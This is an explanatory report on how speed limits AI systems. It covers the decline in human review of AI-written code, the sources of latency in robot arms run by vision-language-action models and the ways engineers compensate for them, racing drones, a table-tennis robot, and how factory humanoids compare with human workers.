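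The exponent of −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If AI doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more. If code and human effort both double, output doubles.

This limit applies only while people do the later work, and companies can give that work to AI too. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but the researchers had no data on outages or on how hard the code would be to maintain. In the Bun port, AI did most of the reviewing from the start.

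A wider study, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), covered 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found less human review where there were more signs of automation. Among contributors it classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their code got relatively little review even before coding agents were in use, so AI probably isn't the whole explanation. Skipping review removes a delay, but people then understand less of the code they are running.

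Getting people to use new software is harder to speed up than writing it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which.

The Bun port also had to wait for people after the code was finished. Sumner merged it on 14 May but still hadn't put out a stable release by 8 July, a wait five times as long as the port had taken. The team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and fixed the problems they found. Sumner's account of the port also took longer to appear than the port did, as Willison (2026) noted. Yet Anthropic had built the new version into its coding tool, Claude Code, by 17 June. Users received it in an ordinary update, and according to Sumner, barely anyone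 noticed. An update can reach a program's existing users within days, whereas people have to decide individually to adopt a new program.

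## A robot arm run by a large model: where the milliseconds go

A coding agent waits for compilers, tests and people. When an AI controls a robot arm, each correction also has to pass through a camera, a motor and a limb. The AI is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" into robot motions. VLAs can have billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and many take tens or hundreds of milliseconds to run. On one robot that engineers timed closely, the model accounted for only about half of the delay before the arm began to respond.

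### From the camera to the gripper

Suppose a bowl starts to slide while the arm is reaching for it. The camera collects enough light for an image and sends it to a computer, where the model turns it into target positions for the joints. Inside the arm, a controller that runs much faster than the model compares each target with the joint's actual position and sets the current in the motor. The motor then has to move the limb through its gears before the gripper can follow the bowl.

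Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, timed these stages on a real robot. They made its joints swing gently back and forth near a screen showing the time, and the camera filmed both the screen and a marker on the arm. The time on the screen gave the age of each image, and the gap between the commanded swing and the filmed one gave the arm's lag.

| Stage | Average delay |
|---|---|
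| Camera captures the image | 17.7 ms |
| Image reaches the computer | 32.8 ms |
| Model computes the motion | 61.6 ms |
| Joint controller, motor, gears and limb respond | 15.3 ms |
| Total | 127.4 ms |

The total is close to a best case, because it leaves out the time to pass data between programs and the wait for the next image. At 30 images a second, that wait averages 17 milliseconds. The arm's sensors take 26 milliseconds to report its joint positions, so the model's information about the arm is slightly out of date too.

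People are slower than this when they rely on their eyes. A person typically needs 200 to 250 milliseconds to press a button after a light comes on. But the body reacts faster to common problems. According to Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a reflex through the spinal cord starts to pull a limb back within about 30 milliseconds of a disturbance, and the brain adds its own response 20 to 30 milliseconds later. Touch lets people tighten their grip on a slipping object in about 75 milliseconds.

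The robot also has a joint controller that can correct the motor up to 1,000 times a second without waiting for the model. But the controller only holds the joint to the last position the model sent, even if the bowl is no longer there.

The slowest stage differs between robots. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2026), a small network that corrects the arm's motion runs in 2 milliseconds, but the whole loop takes 71 because the camera takes 62. The three VLAs in *VILAS* (2026) took 64 to 83 milliseconds. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, cite a seven-billion-parameter VLA that took 321 milliseconds even after being optimised for speed. The model on their own robots took 97 milliseconds. Sending and resizing images, along with other small delays, brought the total to 109 on a fixed robot and 139 on a mobile one with a weaker computer.

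Even a few tens of milliseconds of delay can matter. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot arm that moved smoothly when its small model took 5 milliseconds to respond. When the researchers raised this to 60 milliseconds, the arm jittered and performed much worse. They hadn't trained the model to cope with varying delays, and doing so might have prevented some of the decline.

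### Motors, gears and limbs

The 15.3-millisecond actuator lag that Wu and colleagues measured is less than a third of the 50 milliseconds in the earlier example of Sandberg's formula, and it applies only to small, gentle movements.

The current in a motor usually settles within a few milliseconds, so the motor is rarely the main source of delay. Most arms use gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy joint slowly. A gear ratio of 100 multiplies the motor's turning force by 100, but it multiplies the inertia of the motor's spinning part, as it acts on the joint, by 10,000, the square of the ratio. Gears also add friction and sometimes a little slack.

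Some robot arms are slow to respond. *Phone2Act* (2026) measured the delay in an industrial arm steered by moving a phone, filming both at 240 frames a second. The arm started to move 350 to 440 milliseconds after the phone did. Most of this delay came from the arm's inertia and from built-in software that smooths its motion for safety. A faster chip wouldn't remove the delay from smoothing, because the smoothing is meant to stop the arm from moving abruptly.

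*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) found that each extra 100 milliseconds of gripper delay adds about 200 milliseconds to picking up an object and putting it down. The arm has to wait for the gripper twice, once while it closes and once while it opens.

Once the arm starts to move, its hand needs about 280 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres and stop, if it can accelerate at 5 metres per second squared. With the 127 milliseconds before the arm moves, the whole correction takes about 410 milliseconds. A model that took no time would reduce this to about 350 milliseconds, or by 15%. Halving the travel time would require four times the acceleration, which means four times the force or a quarter of the mass.

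Engineers can compensate for a lag if they know it in advance. The robots in *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024) send each command early by the measured lag of the arm or gripper, so that the motion happens on time. One robot had to toss objects into bins beyond its reach. When the researchers switched off compensation for sensor and motor delays, its success rate fell from 87.5% to 57.5%, partly because the gripper let go at the wrong point in the swing. This feedforward compensation doesn't help when something unexpected happens, such as a bowl sliding.

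### How a slow model drives fast joints

*Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (Truongcao, Nhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most vision-language-action models produce 3 to 10 outputs a second, while the controllers of industrial arms need 500 or more commands a second. Zhang and Deng put the minimum for joint controllers at about 50 commands a second. A model that produced one command per output would therefore be at least five times too slow.

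VLAs get around this with action chunks, which are short sequences of future motions produced in one inference call. π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, can output 50 actions at once, each lasting 20 milliseconds, so one call gives the arm a second of movement. If the robot carries out half of them before switching to a new chunk, two calls a second are enough to supply 50 commands a second. A joint controller that needs 500 commands a second can fill in nine intermediate positions for each one from the model. Chunk sizes range from 8 to 50 actions among the 18 VLAs timed in *VLA-HWBench* (2026).

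The disadvantage is that every action in a chunk depends on the same images. As *πR²* (2026) points out, a robot that has committed to a chunk can't respond to new sensor data until the chunk ends.

Suppose each action lasts 50 milliseconds, the model takes 100 milliseconds to compute a chunk of five actions, and the robot carries out all five before it stops to compute the next chunk. If the bowl starts to slide just after the camera has taken an image, the robot spends 100 milliseconds computing a chunk from that image and 250 carrying it out. It then takes a new image and computes for another 100 milliseconds. The robot therefore takes 450 milliseconds to begin its response, over four times the model's inference latency, not counting delays in the camera or motors. If the bowl is equally likely to start sliding at any moment, the average is 275 milliseconds.

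### How old the robot's information is

A robot can keep moving while the model computes. *VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of this asynchronous execution with synchronous execution, in which the arm stops during computation. It measures "staleness", the average time between taking an image and carrying out an action that depends on it. Let L be the inference latency in steps, where one step is the duration of one action, and let H be the number of actions the robot carries out from each chunk.

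In synchronous execution, the robot carries out the first action L steps after the image, the second after L + 1 steps, and the last after L + H − 1. The average is:

staleness = (H − 1)/2 + L

In "lazy" asynchronous execution, the model starts computing L steps before the robot needs a new chunk of actions, so the chunk arrives just in time. The robot skips the first L actions, whose time has already passed, and carries out the next H. Staleness is the same as in synchronous execution, but the arm never has to stop.

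In "continuous" asynchronous execution, the model starts a new chunk as soon as it finishes the last one. A chunk arrives every L steps, so the robot uses only L actions from each. Those actions rest on images between L and 2L − 1 steps old, which gives an average of:

staleness = (3L − 1)/2

For steps of 50 milliseconds, with L = 2 and H = 5, the three methods compare as follows:

| | Synchronous | Lazy | Continuous |
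|---|---|---|---|
| Average staleness | 200 ms | 200 ms | 125 ms |
| Movement of a 0.1 m/s target in that time | 2 cm | 2 cm | 1.25 cm |
| Staleness of the oldest action | 300 ms | 300 ms | 150 ms |
| Share of time the arm stands still | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Model calls per second | 2.9 | 4 | 10 |

Continuous execution gives fresher information whenever L is smaller than H. The advantage shrinks as the model gets slower, falling to 25 milliseconds at L = 4 and zero at L = 5. Continuous execution also needs 3.5 times as many model calls as synchronous execution in this example, which could be a problem if many robots share one chip.

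### Four tasks with moving targets

Wen and colleagues tested how much these delays matter by giving a simulated arm four tasks: dropping a packet of cream cheese into a moving basket, setting a bowl down on a moving plate, picking up a bowl from a moving cabinet, and opening a drawer in a moving cabinet. The targets followed roughly elliptical paths at speeds from 0.001 to 0.2 metres per second. They ran π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and a third VLA, MolmoAct2, with inference latencies of up to 250 milliseconds and 200 trials of each combination.

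When the target was almost still, 200 milliseconds of latency changed π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points. When the target moved at 0.1 metres per second, the effect of latency was much larger. With synchronous execution, 100 milliseconds of latency cut success at picking up the moving bowl from 86.5% to 74.0%, and at setting the bowl on the plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. With 200 trials each, chance is unlikely to explain either drop or the difference in their size.

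Setting the bowl down requires more precision, because its centre has to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre. π0.5 had learned these tasks from demonstrations with still objects, which did little to teach it to aim ahead of the plate. Even with no latency, the average action uses an image 100 milliseconds old, because the robot carries out five actions from each chunk. Adding 100 milliseconds of latency doubles that age, so the plate moves 2 centimetres instead of 1 between the image and the action. By the last action in a chunk, it has moved 3 centimetres, the full margin. The plate also keeps moving during each pause, while the arm stands still.

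Old images also make the moving bowl harder to pick up, but the pauses did little harm to π0.5's performance. Only the first half of the bowl task involves a moving target. Across all speeds, 200 milliseconds of latency cut the pickup rate from 85% to 73%, while the success rate for placing the bowl afterwards fell only from 94% to 91%.

Wen and colleagues combine the two effects in a formula that treats latency as if it made the target move faster:

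effective speed = actual speed × (1 + a × relative increase in staleness + b × pause per action)

They fitted a and b separately for each task and model. With 100 milliseconds of latency and synchronous execution, staleness doubles, so its relative increase is 1. The robot waits two steps for every five actions, so the pause per action is 0.4. For π0.5, the formula then gives these effective speeds for a target moving at 0.1 metres per second:

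| Task | a (old images) | b (pauses) | Effective speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop packet into basket | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.128 m/s |
| Set bowl on plate | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.146 m/s |
| Pick up moving bowl | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.126 m/s |
| Open moving drawer | −0.03 | 1.41 | 0.153 m/s |

The latency is equivalent to 46% more speed for the plate and 26% more for the moving bowl. The formula is an approximation. Its predictions for π0.5 were typically off by 5.7 percentage points at latencies left out of the fit.

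Pauses are the main problem in the basket and drawer tasks, because the arm has to keep up with the target. Lazy execution is a good test of this because it removes the pauses without making the images more recent. With the basket moving at 0.1 metres per second and a latency of 200 milliseconds, lazy execution raised the success rate from 48.5% to 81.5% for π0.5 and from 57% to 92% for MolmoAct2, but only from 30% to 32% for GR00T. Delay probably wasn't GR00T's main problem, since it succeeded only 52% of the time even with an almost still basket and no latency.

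Fresher images raised success on the plate task. When the model took 50 milliseconds, continuous execution cut image staleness to 50 milliseconds, half that of synchronous execution with no latency. Success at 0.125 metres per second rose from 51.5% to 70.0%. How often a robot updates its plan can therefore matter more than how long the model takes. At 200 milliseconds of latency, neither asynchronous method consistently made up for the loss on the plate or the moving bowl.

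The researchers repeated two of the tasks in another simulator, with a small VLA trained on moving objects. Half of its attempts to pick up a can succeeded when the can moved at 0.080 metres per second. A latency of 240 milliseconds lowered that speed to 0.047 metres per second. Pauses hurt this model most during the pickup, so the stage of a task that is most sensitive to pauses depends on the model as well as the task.

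They also tested MolmoAct2 on a small real arm, with five trials in each setting. It never failed with still objects. With targets moving at 2 centimetres per second, raising the latency from 267 to 467 milliseconds reduced the number of successful trials from three to none for picking up a small bag, and from five to three for dropping it into a bowl. With the bowl moving at 5 centimetres per second and the shorter latency, synchronous execution succeeded twice, lazy execution four times and continuous execution all five times. These effects are in the same direction as in the simulations, but there are too few trials to measure their size. None of the real-robot tests used a latency as short as 100 milliseconds, so the evidence that this delay nearly halves success comes only from simulation.

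### Planning the next motion during the current one

Asynchronous execution has its own problem, because a new chunk can conflict with the one the arm is already executing. For example, the arm may be halfway through passing above an obstacle when a new chunk arrives that passes below it. The arm jerks if the robot switches at once, but may hit the obstacle if the robot averages the two plans.

Black, Galliker and Levine's solution is real-time chunking. When the model starts on a new chunk, the software estimates how many more actions the arm will carry out before the chunk is ready. It fixes those actions and has the model fill in the rest to match, as an image editor fills in a missing part of a photograph. For π0.5, a delay of about 120 milliseconds means fixing the first six of 50 actions. The software also pulls the next 19 towards the old plan, each less strongly than the one before,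 and leaves the last 25 free.

The model produces each chunk by starting with random numbers and refining them over five steps. Real-time chunking adds a correction at every step, which raises the model's own latency from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

The researchers compared the methods in a total of 480 trials on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding shirts. With real-time chunking, the robot worked just as fast after they added 200 milliseconds of delay, but with synchronous execution it slowed steadily as the delay grew. Under added delay, averaging the chunks made the arms shake so badly that their safety stop triggered.

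Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, trained the model to continue from actions that were already fixed, so it needed no extra correction when it ran. They gave it the correct first few actions of each example, varied how many it got, and scored it only on the rest. The total delay was 108 milliseconds, against 135 for the original method. The two methods did about equally well at building cardboard boxes and making espresso, and both were faster than synchronous execution. In simulation, the new version coped better with long delays. However, its developers have to choose the range of delays before training, and it can't pull later actions gently towards the old plan.

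Truongcao and colleagues tried the original method on an arm costing less than $4,000. Putting a garlic bulb in a bowl took 36.8 seconds with synchronous execution and 29.2 seconds with real-time chunking. More efficient software for running the model and arm side by side cut that to 27.4 seconds. Removing the pauses saved about a quarter of the time, and the arm presumably spent most of the remaining time moving.

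Adding 200 milliseconds of delay did no harm in these tests, probably because candles, shirts and cardboard boxes mostly stay where they are until the robot touches them. In one of Wen and colleagues' tasks, by contrast, 100 milliseconds nearly halved success. Real-time chunking keeps the motion smooth and removes the pauses, but it doesn't make the images any newer. The arm carries out the fixed actions whatever happens, and the rest of the chunk still depends on a scene from a tenth of a second or more ago.

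### When the object moves on its own

*DynamicVLA* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with a direct test in which a simulated arm had to pick up and place moving objects. The arm succeeded 39.7% of the time when it switched abruptly between chunks and 39.8% of the time with real-time chunking. Real-time chunking made the motion a little smoother but did not help the arm catch up with the object.

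DynamicVLA, the small model that Wen and colleagues used in their second simulator, has 0.4 billion parameters and takes 226 milliseconds to produce each chunk of actions, or about six steps at 25 actions a second. It starts each chunk as soon as it has finished the last, and the robot discards any action whose time has passed. Together, these two measures raised its success rate from 30.3% to 47.1%. The best of nine other methods trained on the same data reached 13.6%.

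A slower image-processing component raised the time per chunk to 523 milliseconds and cut the success rate to 28.9%. One likely reason is that the robot ran out of actions. Each chunk contains 20 actions, and at that speed 13 of them are too late to use when the chunk arrives. The remaining seven can't cover the 13 steps until the next chunk.

DynamicVLA's lead over the other models may be smaller on other tests, since its developers designed this one. Wen and colleagues found that it adapted poorly to new set-ups and swung its hand wide even when reaching for an almost still can. Every action still depends on an image at least six steps old.

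*Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network that adjusts each action in a chunk using the latest image, while the large model works on the next chunk. In simulated tasks with a delay of ten steps and 40 actions per chunk, the success rate rose from 64.4% to 84.2%.

Another way is to predict the scene. *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) estimates what the camera will show when the arm carries out the new actions, and gives the model that estimate instead of the old image. The estimate is based on the arm's planned movements, so it can account for how the arm will change the view but not for unplanned events, such as someone knocking the table.

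### What faster chips would remove

The model's share of the delay is already shrinking. Wu and colleagues cut their model's time from 61.6 to 22.0 milliseconds on the same chip by having it refine each motion in two steps instead of ten, with a small loss in task performance. That reduces the total in their delay budget from 127 to 88 milliseconds, and the camera and the arm now account for three quarters of it. Even if the model ran instantly, 66 milliseconds would remain, so the first response would be less than twice as fast as it was with ten steps.

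The chip's location also matters. In Wen and colleagues' simulations, π0.5 running on a nearby graphics card had a total latency of 38 milliseconds and set the bowl on a plate moving at 0.075 metres per second in 95% of trials. A faster chip in a distant data centre cut the computing time from 33 to 18 milliseconds, but the network added 200 milliseconds, and the success rate fell to 41.5%.

Faster chips would help most by making long chunks unnecessary. In the example of the sliding bowl, a robot with synchronous execution took 275 milliseconds on average to compute a response. The camera and arm added 66 milliseconds, and the hand took 280 to travel 10 centimetres, for a total of about 620. If the model were instant and the robot took a new image every 50 milliseconds, the average wait would be 25 milliseconds and the whole correction would take about 370, which is 40% less. A faster chip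 couldn't reduce it much further.

The camera accounts for about 50 of the remaining milliseconds. Better cameras and connections could shorten that, though very short exposures collect too little light. Touch sensors or the quick sensors on racing drones avoid some of the delay. The other 300 or so milliseconds depend on the strength of the motors, the mass of the arm and the distance the hand has to travel.

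Some robots move more slowly than their motors allow, partly because of their training. π0.5 moved the robot's hand at nearly the same speed however fast the target was moving. A better model could move the same arm faster, within the limits of its motors and of safety around people.

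## Why racing drones outpace people and factory humanoids do not

A few robots already beat the best humans at tasks that depend on speed. The clearest example is drone racing, in which four-propeller aircraft fly through a series of gates at more than 100 kilometres an hour. But the humanoid robots now working in some factories are usually slower than people doing the same job, sometimes several times slower.

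### Swift and its successors

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, an AI-controlled drone that raced three human champions. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the first to complete three 75-metre laps won. The human pilots had a week to practise on the course. They steered from the ground, watching video from their drones' cameras in a headset.

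Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. If it and its opponents were equally good, Swift would still win at least 15 races about one time in five, so the score alone is weak evidence that it was the better racer. But eight of its ten losses involved a collision with a gate or the other drone, and it lost only two by being slower.

Swift takes 40 milliseconds to turn what it senses into an action, and expert pilots take an average of 220. At 22 metres per second, close to the top speed on that course, a drone travels 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 metres in 220. Swift also left the starting podium 120 milliseconds before the human pilots on average. Its onboard motion sensors measured the drone's acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. The pilots had faster video, at 120 images a second to Swift's 30.

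Quick reactions explain only part of Swift's lead, because the gates don't move and a pilot who knows the course can fly much of it from memory. Swift also gained time by taking tighter turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift had learned to plan over a longer stretch of the course than human pilots, who look no more than one gate ahead.

The network that flies the drone has about 21,000 parameters, while a VLA can have billions. Other software first reduces the camera images and motion readings to 31 numbers, which describe the drone's movement, the corners of the next gate and the previous command. The network's two layers of 128 units turn these into four numbers, one for total thrust and three for rotation.

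Swift learned to fly by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score. A hundred simulated drones flew at once, gaining points for progress towards the next gate and losing them for crashing. One desktop workstation completed the 100 million training steps in 50 minutes.

The simulation wasn't accurate enough by itself, so the researchers flew the real drone for about 50 seconds, measured how its sensors and movements differed from the simulated ones, added those differences to the simulation and trained the network further. In simulated tests with realistic errors, three other methods that lacked this correction couldn't finish a single lap. Nearly all of Swift's trials still took place in simulation, where they ran quickly and crashes didn't damage anything.

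Swift's successors rely less on external equipment. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone from Delft University of Technology that won a human-against-AI knockout in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It flew twice through 11 gates using a single camera, and its developers had no external tracking system to measure its position, even for training. A neural network with three layers of 64 units sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The drone reached 28 metres per second, compared with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second in the first autonomous drone race, in 2016.

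The drone's fastest official time in the knockout was 16.59 seconds, and the best human time from the semi-finals onwards was 19.14. But the official results list no finishing time for the three champions who raced against it, or for the drone in the final, so avoiding a crash apparently mattered as much as speed.

The Delft team had trained several networks, and the faster ones were less reliable. The safest, which took about 23 seconds, completed 88% of its 43 flights. The one that won the time trial took about 17 seconds and completed five of its seven flights. It crashed twice because its turns were so violent that the accelerometer exceeded its limit and gave false readings.

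A human won the next contest, in January 2026, when the pilot Minchan Kim beat an AI drone from a different team in a best-of-nine final after the drone made a late mistake (Dajani, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). That drone had set the fastest lap of any AI team at the event, 12.032 seconds (Bernama, *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*, 2026). AI drones can fly a clean lap faster than human champions, but they don't yet do so every time.

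### A table-tennis arm and a running humanoid

Unlike a drone racing course, which stays still, a table tennis opponent tries to make every shot awkward. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes Ace, an eight-jointed robot built by Sony AI. Nine cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second, and three more systems measure its spin.

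Ace's delay from camera to motor is about 20 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for an elite player. It chooses a new movement only every 32 milliseconds, which adds an average wait of 16 milliseconds. A ball travelling at 20 metres per second covers 4.6 metres in 230 milliseconds, more than the length of the table, so a person has to start moving partly on a guess.

In April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both its matches against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 Ace won at least one match against seven of the eight professionals it faced. It won every match against Miyuu Kihara and Miu Hirano, who were 26th and 31st in the women's world rankings. Against two men ranked outside the top 200, it won half its matches against one and a third against the other. Umpires were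 present when it played these four opponents, but more than half of all the sessions were internal tests without outside umpires.

Ace reacts several times faster than a person but plays only about as well as a strong professional, and one likely reason is its arm. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) gives the design targets as a racket speed of 20 metres per second and a full swing in 0.8 seconds, both taken from human play. A swing takes 40 times as long as one of Ace's reactions. The team built its own arm because, in earlier experiments, air resistance on the racket alone had made an ordinary industrial arm shut down.

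Much of the improvement in 2026 came from a larger network and better training, but Sony AI also took more than four kilograms off the robot and fitted stronger motors to two joints. Ace now hits the ball about as fast as the professionals, though with much less spin.

A humanoid robot can outrun people, so a human shape doesn't in itself make a robot slow. In April 2026, one made by the phone company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record is about 57 minutes, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon, defeating the human world record*. The robot navigated on its own, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026), and only six of 21 robots had finished the race the year before.

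### Humanoids on the factory floor

At a Chinese factory that makes wheel bearings, about a dozen Kuavo humanoids move parts in and out of machines. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that a Kuavo takes 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle and a skilled worker about 15. A fixed robot arm can take as little as 10. Smaller factories still have a reason to consider humanoids, because their production lines change often and a fixed arm needs adapting each time.

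The longest well-documented trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, its Figure 02 humanoids loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours. In each cycle, a robot had to place three parts on a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres. The target was 84 seconds per cycle, including 37 seconds for loading.

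Those totals work out at 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. A robot that met the 84-second target without stopping would load 129 an hour. The robots may often have been waiting for the production line, since 90,000 parts is three for each of the 30,000 cars. Figure doesn't report how often they met the target or how long a worker takes. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, says carmakers almost never publish such comparisons. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* reports that BMW's head of logistics said in August 2026 that humanoids were still slower than people. At the time, a Figure robot was moving parts from containers to trolleys at the same plant.

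On very simple work, humanoids can almost match human speed. *Андроиды выходят на смену*, a survey of factory humanoids in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, describes a contest that Figure held in May 2026. A robot and a person each spent ten hours placing parcels on a moving belt with the barcode facing down. The robot handled 12,732 and the person 12,924, or one every 2.8 seconds for both. The person's ten hours included breaks for lunch and the toilet, and the robot made more mistakes. At a robot training centre in Liuzhou, by contrast, staff said that the robots sorted boxes and packed goods at about 20% of human speed.

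### Working through the night

A slow robot could finish more work in a day than a person if it never stopped. At 37.5 seconds per part, the middle of Kuavo's range, a robot loads 2,304 parts in 24 hours. A person who takes 15 seconds per part and works eight hours without a break loads 1,920. The robot loads 20% more, but it takes 20 hours to match the person's eight-hour total.

| Hours the robot runs per day | Parts loaded | Compared with a person's 1,920 |
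|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2,304 | 120% |
| 20 | 1,920 | 100% |
| 10 | 960 | 50% |
| 2.7 | 263 | 14% |

The last two rows are closer to what factories have reported. At BMW, Figure's robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, or 50 of the 168 hours in a week. The Kuavo robots had run for about 1,000 hours after a year. If each robot ran that long, it averaged 2.7 hours a day.

The running time is more likely the total for the whole group. The robots had produced about 60,000 parts, so a group total would mean each robot handled about 60 parts an hour while running, which is plausible for a robot that sometimes stops. In that case each robot ran for about a quarter of an hour a day. One skilled worker could load 60,000 parts in 31 shifts. Part of the year was presumably spent getting the robots to work at all, so they might do much better in a second year.

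Batteries and breakdowns both limit how long humanoids can work. Most run for two to four hours on a charge, according to a McKinsey estimate cited by Vedomosti. The part of Figure 02 that failed most often was the forearm, where motors, wiring and electronics share a small space that is hard to cool.

Neither problem rules out round-the-clock work. In June 2026 a robot from the Chinese company Agibot carried out 64,828 operations at an electronics factory during a 64-hour broadcast, or one every 3.6 seconds, with a success rate of 99.99%. The low running hours elsewhere are therefore probably due more to how new these robots are than to limits on their endurance.

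The success rate matters because somebody has to clear up each failure. The Kuavo robots succeed a little over 98% of the time. At 98%, a robot that attempted 2,304 parts a day would fail 46 times. If each failure stopped it for five minutes, it would load about 1,950 parts in 24 hours, almost the same number as the person loads in eight. The factory would also need someone on the night shift to restart it. At 99.99%, the robot would fail about once every four days.

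### Why speed on a racecourse doesn't carry over

One reason is that a human drone pilot flies the same machine as the AI, by remote control, and gets no benefit from having a human body, while a humanoid in a bearing factory is compared with a worker who uses their own hands. People who steer humanoids remotely are also slow and clumsy, so a contest between an AI and a remote operator, both using a Kuavo humanoid, might look much more like a drone race.

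Factory work is also harder to simulate than drone racing. A drone touches only air on a good lap, and Kaufmann and colleagues needed only 50 seconds of real flight to correct their simulation. When a robot loads a part, its fingers may slip or the part may catch on an edge, and the result depends on friction and differences of a fraction of a millimetre. City News Service reports that training in simulation alone brings a model to a score of 30 to 60, and practice in a training ground brings it to about 80. Getting success rates above 98% requires data from the production line, where there are oil stains, changing light and misplaced parts.

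This makes each trial much slower. The Kuavo robots made about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the bearing parts steadily. If each grasp took as long as a loading cycle, the practice took 156 hours of robot time. Engineers can divide those hours among several robots, but they can't reduce them to minutes on a workstation.

Some contact is easier to learn. Ace learned its strokes in simulation, and every stroke involves contact between racket and ball. Ace's developers had to model only one kind of ball, one racket and one table, and they could measure all three carefully. The Kuavo robots handle more than ten types of part at 15 workstations.

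Machines struggle with varied conditions even when physical contact isn't a problem. Vedomosti describes a robot that had learned a job at one workstation but failed at the next, where the equipment, layout and lighting were slightly different. Racing drones have the same weakness. Swift could fail if the light changed, and the Delft drone's vision relies on rectangular gates, while a human pilot adapts to another shape without practice. The drones are no more adaptable than the humanoids, but race organisers give them a course that stays the same.

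Engineers can do something similar in a factory by building the production line around a fixed arm, so the arm can load a part in 10 seconds when a person needs 15. Specialised machines, including drones, often outpace people, but general-purpose machines usually don't. Ben Armstrong, who directs the Industrial Performance Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has called humanoids a possible "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", since simpler equipment can do many of the repetitive jobs.

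Failure also matters far less in racing than in manufacturing. Only the fastest run counted in the Abu Dhabi time trial, so the Delft team could win with a network that crashed in two flights out of seven. A loading robot that failed as often would stop the line about every two minutes. Figure's target at BMW was more than 99% accurate placement and no human interventions during a shift. A robot can get closer to that target by moving more slowly and checking more often.

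Factory humanoids also have to move slowly enough to be safe around people. The racing drones fly in an empty space, and Ace's opponents have to stay out of its half of the court. Factories want humanoids because they can work in buildings designed for people, with workers walking past. If the moving part of an arm weighs 5 kilograms, it has 10 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second but only 2.5 at 1 metre per second. Halving the speed makes a collision much less dangerous, but every movement takes twice as long. Engineers can make an industrial arm safe by having it stop immediately, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone.

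The model's response time matters much less here than in a race. If a Kuavo stopped 20 times per part to wait for a response, and each wait lasted the 127 milliseconds that Wu and colleagues measured on their arm, the waits would take up 2.5 of the 37.5 seconds it spends on each part. A model that was faster but no more capable could save at most those 2.5 seconds. A more capable model could save a lot more if it gripped the part correctly on the first try and moved faster when that was safe.

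### Whether robots need a sense of touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, doubts that a better model would be enough. He argues that no robot hand has shown much general dexterity, and that today's humanoids won't learn it because human dexterity depends on touch. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to pressure, stretching and vibration, and developers of humanoids mostly don't try to reproduce them.

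Part of the argument is that a robot trained on videos of people at work can learn where their fingers went, but not how hard they pressed or when the object began to slip. More such video wouldn't supply this information. Even if the robot learned the right response to a slip, it would still need a sensor to detect one. People rely on touch for this because they react faster to touch than to sight.

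The researcher Damon Binder accepts that robot hands are much worse than human hands, but argues that most physical work doesn't need such a capable hand. Binder's main evidence is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. Operators have used robots with simple grippers to do a wide range of household and tabletop tasks. If a person can do a job through a particular robot, the robot's body must be capable of it, and the robot only lacks a good enough controller.

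Binder also points to people who have lost their sense of touch. With anaesthetised fingertips, people grip too hard and fumble quick movements, but they can still pick things up and even hold a brimming glass without spilling. Some people whose hands are permanently numb learn to guide them by eye. Some people also farm, weld and do construction work with a split-hook prosthesis, two rigid fingers that the wearer opens and closes with a cable.

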